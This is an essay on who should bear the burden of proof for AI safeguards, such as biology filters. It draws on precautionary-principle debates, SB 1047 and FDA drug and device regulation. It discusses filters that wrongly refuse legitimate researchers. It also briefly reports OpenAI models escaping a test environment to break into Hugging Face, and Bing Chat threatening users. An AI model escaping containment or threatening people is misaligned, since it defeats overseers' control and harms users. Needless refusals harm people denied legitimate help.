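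Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts the weak form of the principle, which he calls a truism, though a useful one against people who demand certainty. He describes four versions from the legal scholar Richard Stewart. In the mildest, uncertainty doesn't rule out regulation. The second adds a margin of safety to any limit. Unless proponents can show that there is no appreciable risk, the third requires the best available technology and the fourth prohibits the activity. For a model that might help someone make a weapon, the third version would require the best available filter, while the fourth would forbid the release.

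Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids precautions too. Strict testing of new drugs protects patients from dangerous ones but delays good ones. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. Strict limits on arsenic in tap water can make local water systems so expensive that people dig private wells, where arsenic levels may be higher. In each case both the activity and the precaution might do serious harm, and nobody can prove otherwise, so the principle seems to prohibit both. Sunstein thinks people find the principle helpful only because they ignore some of the risks. With AI, they may think about the terrorist a biology filter might stop and overlook the vaccine researcher it might also block.

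The main reply, *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011), argues that Sunstein attacks a caricature. Sachs's version applies only to serious threats and doesn't require anyone to prove zero risk. Legislators decide what an activity's proponent has to show, and they could choose a cost-benefit test. Until the proponent meets that standard, they could require a warning label or a partial restriction instead of a ban. American law already works this way for new drugs and pesticides.

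Sachs's best evidence comes from a law that put the burden of proof on the regulator instead of manufacturers. Under the US chemicals law of 1976, which Congress overhauled in 2016, the Environmental Protection Agency had to prove that a chemical posed an "unreasonable risk" before restricting it. The law didn't require routine risk assessments, and when Sachs wrote, the country lacked basic toxicity data for the vast majority of chemicals in products such as toys and cookware. Manufacturers had little reason to collect data that could only count against them. The same reasoning supports asking AI developers for evidence about their filters as well as their models, since they control the data on both.

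Sachs shows that the strong principle needn't be paralyzing, but an equal burden can be paralyzing if the standard of proof is strict. Suppose a developer may release a model with or without a filter, and must show that its choice is better than the alternative. The evidence gives the filter a 70% chance of being better. If the developer must show only that its choice is more likely than not to be better, it can release the filtered version but not the unfiltered one. If the standard is 95%, it can't release either, which is the problem Sunstein raised.

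### Harms that nobody can undo

Measures against catastrophe deserve a lower standard of proof, because a developer can remove a bad filter in a day but nobody can reverse human extinction. Their supporters should still have to show that the measures would reduce the risk, since even the threat of a terrible pandemic doesn't justify a filter that any terrorist could get around in an hour.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and scientists can estimate that of a huge asteroid impact by extrapolating from thousands of small ones. Human extinction caused by AI has no similar past event and no reliable theory behind it, so forecasters rely on judgment. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median "superforecaster",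 someone with training and a strong record in forecasting, put it at 0.38%.

We can't use past accuracy to decide which forecasters to believe either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. But if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they disagree about only 1% of events, and only slightly. Under a common scoring rule, their average scores differ by roughly 0.01², or 1 in 10,000. Distinguishing that gap from luck would take on the order of 100 million forecasts.

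They conclude that the burden of proof is asymmetric: people who use high estimates of extinction risk to justify restricting freedom must defend those estimates. But they also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commented under the essay that if forecasts are so unreliable, this claim is hard to make with confidence too. The objection is a good one, because unreliable forecasts are a reason to doubt any precise claim about the effects of a restriction, whether favorable or not.

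Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. That is a stricter test than net benefit. The hypothetical filter described earlier would lose $162,000 if we ignored catastrophe, and gain $218,000 if each misuse had a one-in-a-million chance of causing one. A government that followed their advice would reject the filter even if the one-in-a-million figure were right. The reader suggested that policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high. Some measures, such as fixing software flaws that human hackers already exploit, might pass both tests, but many won't.

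### The evidence dilemma

When a harm is new, rules made early may not work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed. Bengio and colleagues describe this as the evidence dilemma. In their report, they try to ease it by gathering what is known and identifying the gaps, but they can't remove it because AI systems gain abilities faster than evidence about their risks emerges.

Waiting can show that a problem is serious without showing whether a remedy works. If criminals use AI to run scams, a government that waits will eventually learn how common the scams are, but it won't learn whether a filter would stop them until somebody tries one.

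*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that evidence-based policy can draw on theoretical predictions, simulations and comparisons with other industries, as well as on harm that has already happened. This is sensible, since engineers calculate how much weight a bridge can bear without waiting for it to collapse. But AI policy simulations depend on assumptions about how attackers and users will behave, and researchers can rarely check these the way an engineer can check the strength of steel.

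Another response is an "if-then commitment", a promise to take a particular precaution if a model gains a particular ability. An essay in the newsletter Transformer gives an example from Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea. If a model could replace an expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons, its developer might have to ensure that even a determined attacker would reliably fail to get such advice from it. Until then, the developer would only need to have a plan and keep testing its models. People who disagree about whether models will gain dangerous abilities can still agree on how to respond if they do.

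The "if" part of an if-then commitment concerns evidence about the risk. A test that shows a model can advise a weapon maker doesn't show that the planned safeguard will prevent this, or how much it will hinder biologists. Developers would need to test the safeguard separately, ideally before a model reaches the threshold, while they still have time to improve it.

### What each side wants proved

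The same confusion between the risk and the remedy appears in the political debate over "evidence-based" AI policy. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill to make developers of large AI models adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He also objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Here he was predicting that the remedy would do harm, but he offered no evidence for it.

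State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, denied in a California State Senate statement that it lacked an empirical basis. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, pointed out that the bill mainly required developers who spend $100 million on a model to write, publish and follow safety protocols of their own choosing. Newsom himself wrote in his veto message that "safety protocols must be adopted", so it is hard to tell what further evidence would have satisfied him.

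*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) loosely groups Newsom with Narayanan and Kapoor, some members of Congress and a group of 17 researchers that includes Rishi Bommasani. In 2024, Bommasani's group argued that the risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. That wording leaves room for cheap or easily reversed measures with less proof. The group also wanted more research on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds beyond existing tools such as search engines.

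The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asks more of regulators. Its *Rules for Robots* says supporters of a rule must show that a problem exists, define the outcome they want, and list and rank the alternatives. The problem must be substantial and usually systemic, so a few striking anecdotes aren't enough.

| Who makes the demand | Who must supply proof | What they must show |
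|---|---|---|
| *Affirmative safety* | AI developers | Risks stay below set limits |
| *Regulating AI* | Promoters of AI | Benefits justify its spread |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Supporters of restrictions | Their risk estimates are sound |
| Bommasani and colleagues | Supporters of highly committal policies | The risk is real and AI adds to it |
| Newsom | Legislators | Rules fit how AI is developing |
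| Competitive Enterprise Institute | Supporters of regulation | A problem exists, and their remedy beats the alternatives |

Most of these demands are for evidence about the risk, but showing net benefit also requires evidence that the intervention works. A study could prove that terrorists use chatbots without showing that a filter would stop them, and a filter could work perfectly against something that hardly ever happens. The institute asks for both kinds of evidence, but it doesn't ask AI companies for comparable proof about their products. It expects them to fix many problems themselves because harm damages their finances and reputations, though that incentive is weak when the harm falls on people who aren't customers.

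### Biased evidence and the tobacco comparison

Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is essential, but argue that a policy based only on existing evidence will neglect some risks, because that evidence is biased in several ways. Companies disclose selectively. For example, Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat sometimes threatened users in 2023. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and it is easier to detect a model insulting an ethnic group than subtler prejudice in its associations.

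Disasters without a precedent are easy to overlook too. Casper and colleagues cite the Challenger space shuttle, which exploded in 1986 after nine successful launches. Most AI researchers also come from a handful of countries, so they may miss problems elsewhere, such as caste prejudice in India. And the industry pays for much of the research. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a study of a few prestigious universities that found 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for or received funding from big technology companies.

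Evidence about safeguards has similar biases, though they don't all favor the same side. A developer can choose which of its filter's results to publish. Researchers can count false refusals more easily than attacks that never happened, so a demand for hard data could lead to the rejection of filters that prevent rare but terrible attacks. But hard data would also leave out the cures that a biology filter delayed, since nobody can count them.

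The harshest charge is that demands for evidence have often been a way to stall. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades emphasizing doubts about the harm they caused. Casper and colleagues ask readers to guess which of three unattributed quotations is about AI. The quotations come from a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and members of Congress writing about SB 1047. Casper and colleagues also found that Bommasani's group didn't disclose in their article that five of its 17 researchers had ties to companies, including Meta and Databricks. Bommasani and many of the same colleagues listed several such ties in a longer version published in 2025.

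The resemblance is a reason to check who is asking for proof and what they stand to gain, but it doesn't make the request wrong. In 1965, there was strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and the US Surgeon General had said so the year before. The industry's tactic was to insist on certainty. A more modest standard, such as the balance of probabilities, would have done little to protect the industry, because a rule against smoking could have met it. Evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe is much thinner. Another difference, which Hiscott notes, is that some leaders of AI companies publicize the dangers of their own technology, though a cynic might say they do so to gain influence over regulation. Precaution can also serve commercial interests. Sunstein observes that European farmers invoked it against American competitors who grew genetically modified crops.

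### Substantive rules and process rules

Casper and colleagues base their own proposal on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules, which limit how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding of a risk can be a legitimate reason, though not always a decisive one, to postpone a substantive rule. But they argue that poor understanding is a reason to adopt process rules, because these can produce the missing evidence.

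"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 goals for governments, including a register of advanced models, independent risk assessments, reports on how people use models after release, protection for whistleblowers and prompt reporting of incidents. By its count, in February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States only one. The paper predicts that mandatory records would change companies' behavior. Lawyers often warn staff not to write down dangers, because the documents could lose the company a lawsuit. If the law required every developer to keep such records, courts could compare a careless company's precautions with those of its rivals.

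By 2025, Bommasani and colleagues were making many of the same recommendations. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require large AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release, and protect independent researchers from legal threats. They also wanted governments to use evidence about possible interventions to decide where to intervene. The two groups still differ in emphasis, but both now want policy to be based on evidence and to help produce it.

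Whether process rules need proof of benefit depends on how much they burden developers. Casper and colleagues call the downside of a registration requirement "practically negligible", because at worst some companies would do unnecessary paperwork. That is plausible for a short form. But an independent risk assessment takes many hours of expert work, and if developers must complete one before each release, a shortage of assessors could delay every new model, in effect banning it temporarily. Casper and colleagues reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already committed to risk assessments, but this doesn't help a small developer that hasn't budgeted for one.

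Their comparison also overstates the rule's benefit. They weigh the paperwork against all the risks AI poses to society, but they should count only the harm the rule prevents. Suppose a reporting rule costs 100 developers $100,000 a year each, or $10 million in total. If its only benefit is to make a $10 billion disaster less likely, it breaks even when it lowers the annual chance of the disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. Good reporting might achieve that, but only if someone reads the reports.

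Some critics fear that process rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the new information persuaded lawmakers, and that a democracy shouldn't be protected from information. This is convincing if the information is balanced. But most of their 15 goals concern risks and precautions, and none specifically requires developers to report false refusals. If lawmakers saw a long list of incidents and nothing about the people whom safeguards had wrongly refused to help, their evidence would be biased in a new way. A reporting rule could correct this with little extra effort by covering both incidents and false refusals.

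Process rules still deserve a lighter burden of proof than bans. They usually restrict people less, and their main promised benefit is easy to check. After two years, a government can find out whether anyone used the reports to make a decision. Sunstein suggests a similar scale for the weak precautionary principle, where slight evidence of harm justifies research, stronger evidence justifies disclosure and still stronger evidence justifies controls.

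### Does the demand for evidence ever end?

A requirement to prove net benefit is itself a measure that somebody imposes on others, and it can do harm by delaying a useful safeguard. By the first premise, its supporters should have to prove that it has a net benefit. They would presumably need a study, but a critic could then ask for evidence that the study has a net benefit, and these demands for evidence could continue forever.

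The regress stops because evidence has limited value. Suppose a filter has a 70% chance of gaining $1 million and a 30% chance of losing $1 million. Adopting it now has an expected value of $400,000. A perfect study would let the developer adopt the filter only if it works, which raises the expected value to $700,000. The study is therefore worth at most $300,000, and a real study, which might give the wrong answer, is worth less. The total cost of the study, any protection lost while the filter waits for the result, and the debate over whether to do the study should stay below that limit. The limit could be billions of dollars for a catastrophic risk, but for a one-line warning it may be lower than the cost of any study, in which case the developer should use its judgment.

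## What drug and device regulators require as proof

American law requires drug companies to prove to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a drug is safe and effective before they can sell it, and they routinely spend tens of millions of dollars on the studies. The demand for proof that AI safeguards have a net benefit is similar, and the FDA has had decades to learn which problems such a rule prevents and what its drawbacks are.

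### How efficacy became a requirement

In 1937, 105 Americans died after taking elixir sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug that a Tennessee company had mixed with a toxic chemical related to antifreeze. *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development* recounts how the outcry led Congress to pass a 1938 law that made companies establish a drug's safety before selling it. But according to an FDA leaflet, a company's application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency intervened.

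Congress reversed that default in 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver had held hearings on high drug prices and the poor evidence behind drug companies' claims, but his bill to lower prices lacked support. Then Americans learned that thalidomide, a German sleeping pill, had been linked to thousands of birth defects in Western Europe, and that Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept it off the US market. As *Orphans in the Market* describes, Congress removed most of the price measures and passed a revised bill on safety and efficacy. Companies now had to show that a drug worked and get FDA approval before selling it.

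The 1962 requirement that drugmakers prove efficacy didn't fit the thalidomide disaster very well. Thalidomide's problem was its safety, and Frances Kelsey of the FDA had already kept it off the US market under the old law. A legislature that passes an AI law after a scandal could also adopt a requirement that doesn't fit the problem well.

The 1962 law also made the FDA review the efficacy of drugs it had approved since 1938 on safety alone. Drugs already on the market therefore needed evidence that they worked, but an AI filter already in use doesn't need such evidence if only its critics have to prove anything.

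### What counts as substantial evidence

The law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug has the effect its maker claims, meaning "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug works. A well-controlled study separates the drug's effect from natural recovery, the placebo effect and biased observation, usually by giving the drug to a randomly chosen half of the patients and hiding who got it.

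Companies test drugs in phases. In phase 1 they give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to study side effects and doses. In phase 2 they look for signs of benefit in up to a few hundred patients. Phase 3 usually includes the "pivotal" trials on which approval depends, with hundreds or thousands of patients. Many drugs fail in the earlier phases, so those that reach phase 3 are more likely to work than a drug picked at random.

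The FDA's standard for drugs is close to a test of net benefit. Its draft guidance to companies, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), explains that a drug must be effective and its benefits must outweigh its risks, and that a riskier drug may need a larger and more certain benefit.

For decades the FDA normally expected two pivotal trials, although since 1997 the law has let it accept one trial with "confirmatory evidence", such as trials of a similar drug. In February 2026, two of the agency's leaders announced that one trial would be the new default. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) argues that scientists now know enough about how drugs work to make a second trial unnecessary in most cases. Draft guidance followed in June.

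A second trial mainly protects against a useless drug passing by luck. Prasad and Makary calculate that a useless drug will pass one trial 250 times in 10,000 and two trials only about 6 times. How much this matters depends on what share of the drugs companies test are useless. Suppose they test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. If one trial is enough, 90 working drugs and about 22 useless ones pass, so a fifth of the approved drugs don't work. If two are required, 81 working drugs pass and probably no useless ones. But if 500 of the 1,000 drugs work, useless drugs make up less than 3% of approvals even with one trial. The draft guidance therefore suggests a stricter statistical threshold for a single trial when there was little reason to expect the drug to work.

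The change is smaller than it sounds, since more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 had only one pivotal trial, according to BioPharma Dive. It may matter more for who has to justify the number of trials. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), thinks the draft could make the FDA justify asking for a second trial, where companies used to justify leaving it out. Patricia Zettler, an expert on FDA law, told STAT for *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs* that critics already thought the agency accepted single trials too often before the change.

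### The heart drugs that passed the wrong test

A well-controlled trial can still measure the wrong thing. Seeing whether patients live longer takes years, so researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, an easily measured stand-in for the outcome that matters. A cancer trial might measure whether tumors shrink. An AI model's score on a safety test is also a surrogate.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed how badly a surrogate outcome can mislead. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Certain drugs suppress the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect the drugs to save lives.

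Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* records that the trial began enrolling patients at 27 centers in June 1987. Patients first tried the drugs knowing what they were taking, and if they responded, researchers then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. The trial therefore tested the drugs on people in whom they seemed to work.

In April 1989 the researchers stopped giving patients two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many were dying. After an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991). The death rates were 8.3% and 3.5%, a difference of about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Irregular heartbeats killed 43 people on the drugs and 16 on the placebo, so the drugs increased the kind of death they were supposed to prevent. The researchers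 kept testing the third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when they stopped early again because of excess deaths.

Earlier data on more than 3,000 patients had shown no sign of this danger, according to *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990). One likely reason is that people with damaged hearts often die of irregular heartbeats anyway, so a doctor whose patient died while taking flecainide had little reason to suspect the drug. Researchers needed a comparison group to detect the harm.

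Surrogates can also predict accurately whether a drug will help patients. Prasad and Makary give the example of imatinib, a leukemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 because it improved patients' blood counts. Scientists understood how it worked, and deaths from the disease later fell enough to show in national statistics. But the case for the heart drugs had also sounded reasonable before the trial.

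### Approval first, confirmation later

The FDA deals with this uncertainty partly by accepting some surrogates provisionally. A validated surrogate, meaning one with good evidence that improving it benefits patients, can support ordinary approval. A surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit can support accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992 for serious conditions. The company can then sell the drug but normally has to run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients benefit. If they don't, the FDA can withdraw approval.

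Accelerated approval still requires substantial evidence, but only of an effect on the surrogate. The FDA accepts more doubt about whether patients benefit in exchange for a promise of better evidence later. That promise is hard to enforce because a company already selling its drug has less reason to hurry. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. A confirmatory trial published in 2019 found no benefit, but the FDA didn't withdraw approval until 2023. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

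Many surrogates never undergo this second test. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports a study of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades, in which most approvals were regular ones that extended a drug to new uses on the basis of surrogates. Regular approval doesn't carry the same duty to confirm the benefit afterwards.

### Medical devices and the risk they pose

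The FDA sets stricter requirements for riskier medical devices. Class I covers simple products such as bandages, and most products in this class can be sold without any review. Class II covers moderate-risk devices, such as powered wheelchairs. Class III covers devices that keep people alive or could seriously hurt them, such as pacemakers.

Most class II devices that need a review go through "clearance", in which the maker has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate and be as safe and effective, and any differences in technology must not raise new kinds of safety questions. Laboratory tests are often enough to show this. A class III device normally needs full approval, which requires "reasonable assurance" that it is safe and effective. The maker usually has to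 provide clinical data, but not always from a randomized trial.

| Route to market | What the maker shows first |
|---|---|
| Ordinary drug approval | Substantial evidence of a benefit to patients, or of an effect on a validated surrogate |
| Accelerated drug approval | Substantial evidence of an effect on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit |
| Class III device approval | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |
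| Class II device clearance | Substantial equivalence to a device already on sale |
| Most class I devices | No proof, though general rules on manufacturing and labeling apply |

Clearance saves companies from proving the same thing repeatedly. But if each device only has to match the one before, small differences can add up until the tenth is very different from the first, and the first may never have gone through a clinical trial. The FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL, a metal-on-metal artificial hip, as equivalent to older hips without requiring a trial in patients. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after data from the joint replacement registry in England and Wales showed that about 13% of patients needed another operation within five years.

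The registry is a form of surveillance after sale, which matters more when a regulator requires less proof at the start. American makers of drugs and devices must report serious injuries and deaths they learn of, and the FDA can require further studies or new warnings. But injury reports don't show how common a problem is, because people don't report every case and the number of patients who used the product may be unknown. A registry is more informative because it also records successful operations. For an AI filter, complaints about refusals are like injury reports, while a random sample of all the requests it handled would be more like a registry.

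### Did the 1962 law cost more lives than it saved?

Sam Peltzman, the economist who studied car safety rules, published a critique of the 1962 drug law in 1973. By his count, American companies introduced an average of about 42 entirely new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. According to *Spotlight* (1976), in the libertarian magazine Reason, Peltzman concluded that the law had doubled the cost of developing a drug without reducing the proportion of ineffective ones. He also concluded that sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented amounted to a net cost of $300–400 million a year.

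A fall in new drugs after a law doesn't prove that the law caused it. New drugs also became scarcer in Britain during the 1960s, so other causes were probably involved, such as companies having already made the easier discoveries. And losing a drug harms patients only if the drug would have worked. Peltzman judged whether new drugs worked partly by how well demand for them held up, assuming that doctors would stop prescribing useless ones. The heart drugs are a good reason to doubt that assumption, because if doctors could miss that a drug was killing one patient in 21, they could easily miss that another did nothing.

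Still, Peltzman was right that delay harms people. *Peltzman Revisited*, a more recent economic analysis, finds that accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". But manufacturers had tested the first Covid vaccines in randomized trials with tens of thousands of people. The vaccines' success supports running and reviewing trials quickly more than it supports skipping them.

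### Setting the threshold by the harm of each mistake

Researchers can ask how strict the FDA should be for each disease, rather than whether it is too strict in general. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the best approval threshold from the harm of approving a useless drug and the harm of rejecting a good one. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) set out the method in an earlier version of the paper.

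Montazerhodjat and Lo first rate the harm of approving a useless drug and the harm of rejecting a good one on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). If the FDA approves a useless drug, patients suffer its side effects, which are rated 0.07 per patient based on national data on harm from medical treatment. If the FDA rejects a good drug, patients continue to suffer from the disease. This harm is 0.71 per patient for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal, and 0.05 for prostate cancer, which most patients survive for years. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that the drug has a 50% chance of working.

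The next step is to choose the trial's size. Each additional patient makes the result more reliable, but exposes one more person to a drug that may be useless and toxic and, if the drug works, delays it for everybody else. For pancreatic cancer, the best size is 1,027 patients in each group.

Finally, they choose how good the result has to be. Let *z* be the difference between the two groups, divided by its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance. For a useless drug, *z* averages 0. For a working drug it averages some larger number, *D*, which grows with the size of the trial. If *c*₁ is the harm per patient from a useless drug and *c*₂ the harm per patient from missing a good one, the FDA should approve the drug when

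*z* > *D*/2 − ln(*c*₂/*c*₁)/*D*.

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the logarithm is zero and the cutoff is halfway between the averages for a useless drug and a working one. If missing a good drug is worse, the cutoff falls.

In the pancreatic cancer trial, *D* is about 2.83, so the halfway point is 1.42. Missing a good drug is about ten times as harmful as approving a useless one, which lowers the cutoff to about 0.59. At that cutoff, a useless drug would pass 27.9% of the time, and about 1% of the drugs that work would fail. At the conventional cutoff of 1.96, a useless drug would pass only 2.5% of the time, but in a trial of this size about 19% of the drugs that work would fail.

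| Disease | Harm per patient of missing a good drug | Patients per group | Best chance of passing a useless drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

By this reckoning, the usual 2.5% threshold is much too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for prostate cancer. The final version by Isakov and colleagues gives similar ranges, 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer.

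The same reasoning underlies the earlier rule for safeguards, in which the required probability of doing good depends on the ratio of the two harms. Among drugs that only just pass, one for pancreatic cancer has about a 9% chance of working, compared with 58% for one for prostate cancer.

The exact thresholds are less reliable than the principle. The method counts the whole burden of the disease as the harm from rejecting a good drug, as if every good drug were a cure. If a pancreatic cancer drug would relieve only a tenth of the burden, the best threshold in a trial of the same size would be about 8%. The thresholds also depend heavily on the assumed chance of success. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that raising it from 50% to 60% would raise the pancreatic cancer threshold from 27.9% to 51.2%. A lenient threshold might also tempt companies to test more drugs that are unlikely to work, which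 would make the 50% assumption less accurate.

The FDA's draft guidance accepts the general idea but doesn't adopt a formula. It allows a more lenient threshold in some cases, depending on the consequences of each kind of mistake, and mentions that many patients with serious illnesses would accept less certainty in return for earlier access.

### How well the comparison fits AI safeguards

An AI filter is more like a vaccine than a cancer drug, because a developer applies it to everyone to prevent a rare harm. Regulators tend to tolerate fewer side effects in a product for healthy people, and most of a filter's users were never going to attack anyone. But unlike a vaccine, which usually protects the person who takes it, a filter mostly protects other people, so its users have less reason to put up with its side effects.

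Filters also change much faster than drugs. A pill's active ingredient can stay the same for decades, while Anthropic replaced its first biology classifier for Fable 5 in about two months. If every new version needed a trial lasting years, developers would have to keep using older, worse filters in the meantime. Under a process like clearance, a developer could instead show that a new version blocks at least as many attacks as the old one with no more false refusals. As with the hips, this works only if someone tested the first version properly and someone occasionally compares the latest version with no filter. The FDA already lets makers of some AI-based medical devices get a plan for future updates approved in advance, so they needn't apply again for each update.

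Filters also differ from drugs because they face attackers. A tumor may become resistant to a drug, but attackers can share a way around a filter online, so a filter that passed an excellent trial in March could be nearly useless in April. Antibiotics are a closer comparison, since bacteria evolve resistance and doctors have to keep checking whether the drugs still work. Evidence from before release goes out of date for filters too, which makes surveillance more important.

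The hardest problem is proving that a safeguard prevents something that has never happened. Drug regulators face a similar problem with nerve gas antidotes. Nobody can ethically expose volunteers to nerve gas, so the FDA's "Animal Rule" allows evidence of efficacy from animal studies. Staged attacks on an AI filter are similar, because researchers have to infer from artificial tests how the filter would perform in a real emergency. But the exception covers only evidence that is impossible to get. The maker of an antidote can still test it for side effects in people, and the developer of a filter against biological weapons can still count how many biologists it wrongly refuses.

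People who want an "FDA for AI" usually mean that a regulator should approve powerful models before release. Such an agency might evaluate a model together with its filter, as the FDA considers a drug together with its label. But a very useful model could then pass with a needlessly strict filter, because the package's benefits would still outweigh its harms. The agency would have to compare versions of the model that differ only in their filters to find out whether the filter itself does any good.

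Approval also works best when a regulator can control the supply. The FDA can stop a factory from shipping a drug, but once a developer has published an open-weight model, nobody can collect all the copies. A model can also do harm before its developer asks to release it. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a test environment, so a rule covering only sales would have applied too late. Drug regulation covers experiments as well as sales. Before 1962, companies could send experimental drugs to qualified researchers fairly freely if they labeled the drugs as experimental. Now a company generally needs the FDA's permission before it first tests a new drug on people.

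## Safety interventions that were tested after adoption

A company normally has to test a drug on patients before selling it, but the FDA can add a warning to the drug's label without testing whether the warning helps anyone. Researchers then have to study the warning after it has reached the whole country, when it's hard to tell what would have happened without it.

### The antidepressant warning

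In October 2003 the FDA warned that antidepressants might make some people under 18 suicidal. In January 2005 it required a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label, and in 2007 it extended the warning to patients up to age 24. The agency wanted doctors to watch young patients for suicidal thoughts, especially soon after treatment began.

*In Defense of the Boxed Warning* (Stone, Mosholder and Hammad, 2026) reports that in randomized trials on children, suicidal thinking or behavior was about twice as common on antidepressants as on a placebo (relative risk 1.95, 95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98). Nobody in these trials died by suicide. But *Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020) points out that most of the trials excluded young people who were already suicidal, and that doctors saw the participants very regularly.

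These trials are good evidence that the drugs carry a risk, but they don't show whether warning people about it does more good than harm. Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*, looked for studies of the warnings themselves. They found 34 and relied on the 11 that met their criteria for reducing bias.

Only one of the 11 had measured whether doctors monitored patients more closely, which was the purpose of the warnings. MDedge's *FDA Antidepressant Warnings Tied to Increase in Suicidality* reports that fewer than 5% of young patients were seen as often as the FDA recommended, the same share as before the warnings. HMP Global Learning Network reports that Soumerai and colleagues advise caution about this finding because so little research has been done on monitoring.

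There was more evidence on the side effects of the FDA's antidepressant warnings. In four studies covering more than 12 million patients, doctor visits for depression and diagnoses of depression had been rising before the warnings, then fell by 20–45%. Seven studies found that antidepressant use fell by 20–50%. Three found that psychiatric drug poisonings (a stand-in for suicide attempts) and suicides had been flat or falling among young people, then rose abruptly. No study found that care improved or suicides fell. Soumerai and colleagues concluded that the FDA should reconsider the boxed warning.

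### What an interrupted time series can show

Studies like these use a method called an interrupted time series. Researchers measure an outcome many times before and after a measure takes effect, extend the earlier trend forward, and compare it with what happened. The standard model is

*Y* = β₀ + β₁*T* + β₂*X* + β₃(*T* − *T*₀)*X*.

*Y* is the outcome at time *T*, and *T*₀ is when the measure began. *X* is 0 before *T*₀ and 1 afterwards. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the slope before *T*₀, β₂ is the jump at *T*₀, and β₃ is the change in slope after *T*₀.

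Interrupted time series regression works best when the measure has a clear starting date and the outcome responds quickly. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, use the example of Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on January 10, 2005. Using 59 months of hospital data, they estimate that admissions for heart attacks and similar emergencies fell by 11%. Slow changes, such as an aging population, rarely bias the estimate because the earlier trend already includes them. But the method can't separate the ban's effect from the effect of anything else that changed at about the same time and influenced heart health.

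Researchers have checked the interrupted time series method against randomized trials. *Testing the Validity of the Single Interrupted Time Series Design* (Baicker and Svoronos, 2019) used an experiment in Oregon that offered public health insurance to some people at random. The experiment found that insurance increased emergency room visits, but a time series of only the people who got insurance showed a large decrease. The paper also cites an earlier comparison covering nine changes to health care, such as alerts for doctors. The time series and the trial largely agreed in eight cases, and in the ninth they agreed once the researchers added a comparison group.

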